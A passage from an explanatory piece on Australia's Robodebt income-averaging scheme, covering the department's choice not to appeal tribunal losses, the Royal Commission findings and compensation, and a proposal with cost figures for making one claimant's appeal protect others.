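Officials had previously used tax data mainly as a reason to investigate. They often obtained payslips or wrote to employers before deciding that someone had a debt. Under Robodebt, the department asked the person to explain the difference between her annual earnings and what she had declared. If she did not provide enough detail, it could demand money based on an average. The department still had a legal duty to establish that a debt existed, but in practice she had to disprove it, sometimes with five-year-old payslips from an employer that had closed.

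Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases from March 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. The solicitor-general did not give similar advice until 2019. Carney also held that the department had legal powers to get the wage records and could not rely on the claimant's failure to produce them.

The department did not appeal against these rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and they did not bind the department in other cases, so the department could cancel the debts of the people who won and continue to average everyone else's income. An appeal would have risked a public ruling from a higher court, so it was safer to accept the losses. The government did not concede in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

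By then the department had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and criticized the department's failure to respond properly to the tribunal's rulings. The government has refunded the money it collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a 2020 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

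The Royal Commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect social security policy, which would let later claimants' lawyers cite them. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point common to many cases either to appeal or to stop acting on the rejected view. One claimant's appeal could then protect people who never bring their own, which would answer much of the objection that few people appeal.

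Even with such a rule, it would not be safe to rely on appeals when most first decisions are wrong. Appeals save money by limiting fact-finding to a small number of disputes. In the example of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, the agency had to hear only 600 appeals. If 85 percent of the decisions were wrong, as were those MiDAS made alone, and people appealed four in five of the wrong ones, the agency would have to hear 6,800. At 200 each, these appeals would cost 1,360,000, about two-thirds of the cost of checking every case at the start, and 1,700 people would still have a false decision against them.
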